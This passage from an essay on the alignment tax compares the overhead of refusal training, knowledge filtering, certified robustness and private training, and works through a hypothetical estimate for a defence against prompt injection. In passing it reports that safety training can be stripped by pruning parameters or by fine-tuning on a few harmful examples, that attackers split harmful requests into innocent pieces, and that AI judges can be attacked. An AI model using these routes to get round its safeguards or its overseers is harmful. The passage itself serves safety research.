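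Refusing dangerous requests looks more like robustness, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Refusal adds less overhead than robust image classification for two reasons. First, a language model can decline to answer, while a robust image classifier must still name the object in an altered picture. Rando and colleagues discuss the view that this makes jailbreaks easier to stop than adversarial images, but reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into several innocent questions. Second, a separate filter can do the refusing, as Anthropic's classifiers do for about 1% extra compute.

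The low overhead of refusal may also explain why it is fragile. In work cited by *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, researchers disabled a model's safety training by removing about 3% of its parameters, with little effect on its usefulness. Others removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples. If refusal is this separate from everything else a model does, it can be easily added by developers and removed by attackers. Refusals that survived these attacks might have a higher overhead.

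Removing dangerous knowledge is closest to private training, since both limit what a model learns from its data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, excluding individual medical tokens rather than whole documents from training. On two medical exams, the largest filtered model scored about as well as guessing. Its performance dropped slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects.

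An ordinary model could match the largest filtered model's loss on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. This figure measures the filter's effectiveness, not its overhead, which consists of reduced performance in biology and the work of building and running the filter. Filtering removed proportionally more medical ability from larger models, so in this case the safety technique became more effective with scale.

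Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a different method on a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They reserved part of the network for biology, let articles labelled as biology update only that part, and set that part to zero after training. The model needed 6% more compute to reach a given loss on general topics. Labelling errors add to the overhead. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) caught 98% of the dangerous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was dangerous, so developers would have to discard over 8% of the training data.

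These overheads are far smaller than those of private training because the developer knows which topic to remove, whereas differential privacy must protect every record, including harmless ones. Differential privacy would also be unsuitable for removing a topic, since it lets a model learn whatever many records share. The comparison with privacy becomes more worrying when dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. Rando and colleagues give the example of bioweapons and virology, where removing one without the other may be impossible even with perfect labels.

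A guarantee that a system will never take some action can be very easy or very hard to provide. If all payments pass through one program, the developer can block them there, whatever the model outputs. This also stops legitimate payments, but it requires no proof about the neural network. Deleting customer data is harder to rule out, because an agent with access to a computer can do it with countless commands. If no outside check can catch them all, the guarantee requires a proof about the network itself, as in certified robustness.

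Image results may understate the difficulty in that case, because a certificate covers only changes below a stated size, and someone attacking a language model can write anything. But a company may need the guarantee for only a few tasks. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* proposes reserving expensive, very safe systems for the less than 1% of tasks that could end in catastrophe. If all tasks are the same size and the safe system costs ten times as much, using it for 1% of them raises the total cost by 9%. If it costs a hundred times as much, the total nearly doubles. The plan also needs a reliable way to recognise the dangerous tasks, which an attacker would try to disguise.

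### Lessons that carry over

Stricter requirements reduce performance more. Accuracy falls further as ε shrinks in private training and as the radius grows in certified training, and Qwen's mathematics score fell steadily as Zhu and colleagues strengthened alignment. But the choice of method can matter more than strictness. For example, restating the DirectRefusal data in the model's own words recovered most of the lost reasoning ability with little loss of safety. The link between strictness and performance therefore holds only within a single method, and developers cannot use it to compare methods.

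First measurements tend to overstate the overhead a requirement must impose. Better settings made private image classifiers more accurate, and newer smoothing methods made certificates much faster to compute, without weakening the guarantees. Early results improve like this because researchers have spent years tuning ordinary training, while any new constraint starts with settings chosen for something else. For alignment, though, early measurements can also be too low. Five heuristic privacy defences seemed to protect privacy with little loss of accuracy until Aerni and colleagues attacked them properly, and most alignment techniques have no more proof behind them than those defences had. An early estimate of alignment's overhead is likely to be too high only if the model has the property that the test was meant to measure.

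Average scores can hide large losses on particular tasks. Private models failed on new facts while their general scores held up, and the aligned model in *SAVeR²* lost 6 points in programming while its overall average barely moved. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found another loss that standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning would not have revealed. Alignment training widened the gap in predictability between models and professional writers when writing stories. On some measures, this added gap shrank as models grew from 4 to 32 billion parameters.

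The causes may differ, since clipping and noise do the most damage to rare examples and creative writing is not rare. That is a good reason to borrow only the practice of checking each kind of task separately, not the explanation for the damage.

The scarce resource in private training is the number of people in the data rather than compute, and in alignment it could be reliable judgement of the model's work. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites experiments in which oversight succeeded less often as the gap between the overseer and the overseen model widened. There is some evidence against a shortage of judgement, since ten examples of refusal training were enough to make most of a model's responses safe, and language models now do much of the judging. But Rando and colleagues note that automatic judges are less accurate than people and open to attack. A defence built like the judge can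 also score almost perfectly while failing on the cases the judge gets wrong. A shortage of judgement seems most likely for work that people cannot easily check.

### Lessons that do not

The fitted exponents should not be applied outside the settings where they were measured. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* analysed the same family of text classifiers, trained against the same attack, on four tasks. The compute needed to reach the safety target grew with model size to the power of 0.60 for spam, 0.49 for comparing word lengths, 0.40 for matching passwords and 0.35 for film reviews. For a model a thousand times larger, the highest exponent implies 63 times as much compute and the lowest implies 11 times as much. Since the exponents differ this much between simple text tasks, those measured on image classifiers can hardly be expected to hold for assistants.

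Even the direction of a trend with model size can depend on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that presents the training examples in planned stages. On unfamiliar prompts, the staged version lowered the rate of harmful responses by 1.6 percentage points more than ordinary DPO at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points more at 4 billion and 29 points more at 8 billion. The staged version's rate stayed between 2% and 8%, while ordinary DPO did much worse on the larger models. Testing only ordinary DPO would have suggested that larger models are harder to make safe, though each result comes from a single training run.

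A defender of exponents could argue that power laws have described too many kinds of training to ignore. That is a reason to try fitting a power law to alignment data, with newly fitted parameters.

The growth of noise with the square root of the number of parameters does not apply to alignment either. It occurs because DP-SGD adds independent noise to every parameter, which alignment training does not do. Human ratings are noisy too, but a larger model does not make them noisier. The square-root growth would apply if a developer aligned a model with private training on users' conversations, and the developer would then incur the overhead of both privacy and alignment.

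Results on robustness to small pixel changes are the hardest to dismiss. Rando and colleagues argue that researchers who cannot solve small, formal problems have little hope of solving larger, vaguer ones. Their argument is a fair reason for pessimism about a requirement that must hold on every input. But it does not provide an estimate of the cost of alignment, because the measured losses depend on the maximum size of the pixel changes, which has no counterpart in language, and on the need to label every altered image correctly.

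### Safety tax functions

A single number for the alignment tax would also not show how the tax changes as AI becomes more capable. In his essay *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt treats the safety a dangerous technology needs, S, as a function of its capability, C. He measures both by the total investment required, for example in dollars, and defines the tax as the ratio S/C. If developers have spent $100 million on capability and need $10 million of safety work at that level, the tax is 10%.

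Some safety problems can be solved once. After builders learn to use fire-resistant materials, they can use them in ever larger buildings, and S levels off. Other problems are ongoing, as in computer security, where each new system brings new weaknesses. Leike drew a similar distinction for AI. Developers might need a fixed amount of alignment research for every new generation, or they might find one solution that works indefinitely. He warned that in the first case, alignment taxes could compound if each generation of AI does the alignment research for the next.

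Cotton-Barratt expects the safety overhead of most technologies to peak midway through their development. A weak technology needs little safety work and a mature one needs only upkeep, but in between, developers also have to do the safety research. For AI, he places the peak at mildly to moderately superintelligent systems. The height of the peak matters most for coordination, followed by how suddenly it arrives and how long it lasts. The final level of overhead also matters, because competitors have time to exploit it in the long run. Kokotajlo similarly argued that, given enough time, even minor differences in cost and performance can determine which AI systems win.

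Neither private nor certified training has so far been a problem that researchers could solve once and be finished with. If ε and the number of people in the training data are fixed, more compute cannot lower a private model's loss below a certain floor. Larger LipNeXt models certified about the same share of their correct predictions as smaller ones.

But both fields keep the requirement constant as the model improves, whereas in Cotton-Barratt's picture S rises because a more capable technology is more dangerous. Experience with a constant ε or radius therefore cannot locate the peak. It is more informative about what he calls safety contours, each of which shows the investment needed to keep risk at one level. He expects the contours to be close together for well-understood problems and far apart for AI. In private training, they are closer together when the data come from more people.

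The share of a budget spent on alignment can also fall as models grow and then rise again. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* models the effort to correct each kind of fault as a × N^α, where N is model size. If the budget grows in proportion to N, the share spent on a fault falls when α is below 1 and rises when α is above 1. Suppose one fault takes 1% of the budget with α = 0.5, and another takes 0.01% with α = 1.5. Together they take 1.01% at first, and after a hundredfold increase in model size they take 0.1% each, or 0.2% in total. After another hundredfold increase, the total is back at 1.01% and growing. Researchers who measured only the smaller models would have seen the total fall and missed the fault that eventually dominates.

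### A worked estimate

These lessons suggest how to measure the overhead of a new technique. Suppose a developer has built one that stops an AI agent from obeying hostile instructions hidden in web pages. The figures below are hypothetical.

The developer first requires the same strength of the property at every model size. At most 1% of the attacks in a test set may succeed, and the agent may refuse at most 2% of harmless tasks. These attacks differ from those used in training. A second test gives the attacker more compute as the model grows, because an attacker with a fixed amount of compute may find a smaller share of a stronger model's weaknesses.

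The next step is to tune each model separately. The smallest constrained model scores 54 with the ordinary model's settings, which is 6 points behind, and 57 with its own settings, which is 3 points behind. The ordinary models gain 2 points per doubling of compute, so separate tuning cuts the apparent compute multiplier from 2^(6/2) = 8 to 2^(3/2) ≈ 2.8.

The developer then trains both versions at three sizes. Each step multiplies both parameters and training tokens by 4, and therefore compute by 16.

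| Parameters | Ordinary score | Constrained score | Gap | Multiplier from ordinary curve | Multiplier to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 60 | 57 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 4 billion | 68 | 66 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 16 billion | 76 | 74.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | not measured |

The first multiplier comes from the ordinary models' curve, as did Rathi and Radford's figure of 7,000. The second comes from the constrained models' curve. Between the first two sizes, the constrained models gain 9 points in four doublings of compute, so making up 3 points takes 1.33 doublings, or 2.5 times the compute. Calculating the second multiplier for the largest model would require training a bigger constrained model or extrapolating.

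Measuring gaps this small requires a large test. With 1,000 tasks, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, almost as large as the gap at 16 billion parameters.

The developer also reports results for each of the ten groups of tasks in the average. In nine of them, the gap averages 2.2 points at the smallest size, 1.1 at the middle size and 0.5 at the largest. In the tenth, the user asks the agent to follow instructions on a web page, such as an installation guide, and the gap is 10.5 points at every size. If ordinary scores in that group also rise by 2 points per doubling, the multiplier is 38, compared with 1.7 for the average.

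Young recommends plotting the tax on each task against the width of the model. A tax that shrinks as the model gets wider comes from accidental overlap, which larger models can remove, while one that levels off suggests a real conflict. The tenth group has a real conflict, because the technique teaches the agent to distrust instructions on web pages and these tasks require it to follow them.

A power law fitted to the three average gaps has an exponent of −0.25 and predicts an average gap of about 1.0 point at 64 billion parameters and 0.7 at 256 billion. But the tenth group alone adds 1.05 points to the average. If its gap stays the same and the others keep halving, the average gaps will be about 1.3 and 1.2 points. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* proves that a single power law fitted to small models always underestimates the total for larger ones in this way when that total combines power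 laws with different exponents.

Three model sizes also leave the exponent very uncertain. By the paper's error formula, its 95% interval runs from −0.56 to 0.06, so the data do not rule out a constant gap. Five sizes over the same range, with the same scatter, would narrow the interval to about ±0.07. The paper recommends at least five sizes spanning a hundredfold range. The developer can therefore report a multiplier of 1.7 at 16 billion parameters, along with the 38 for the worst-hit tasks, and treat the figure for 64 billion as a prediction to check. The fit cannot be used to estimate the overhead under a stricter limit, against a new kind of attack, or for an agent with abilities that all three models lacked.
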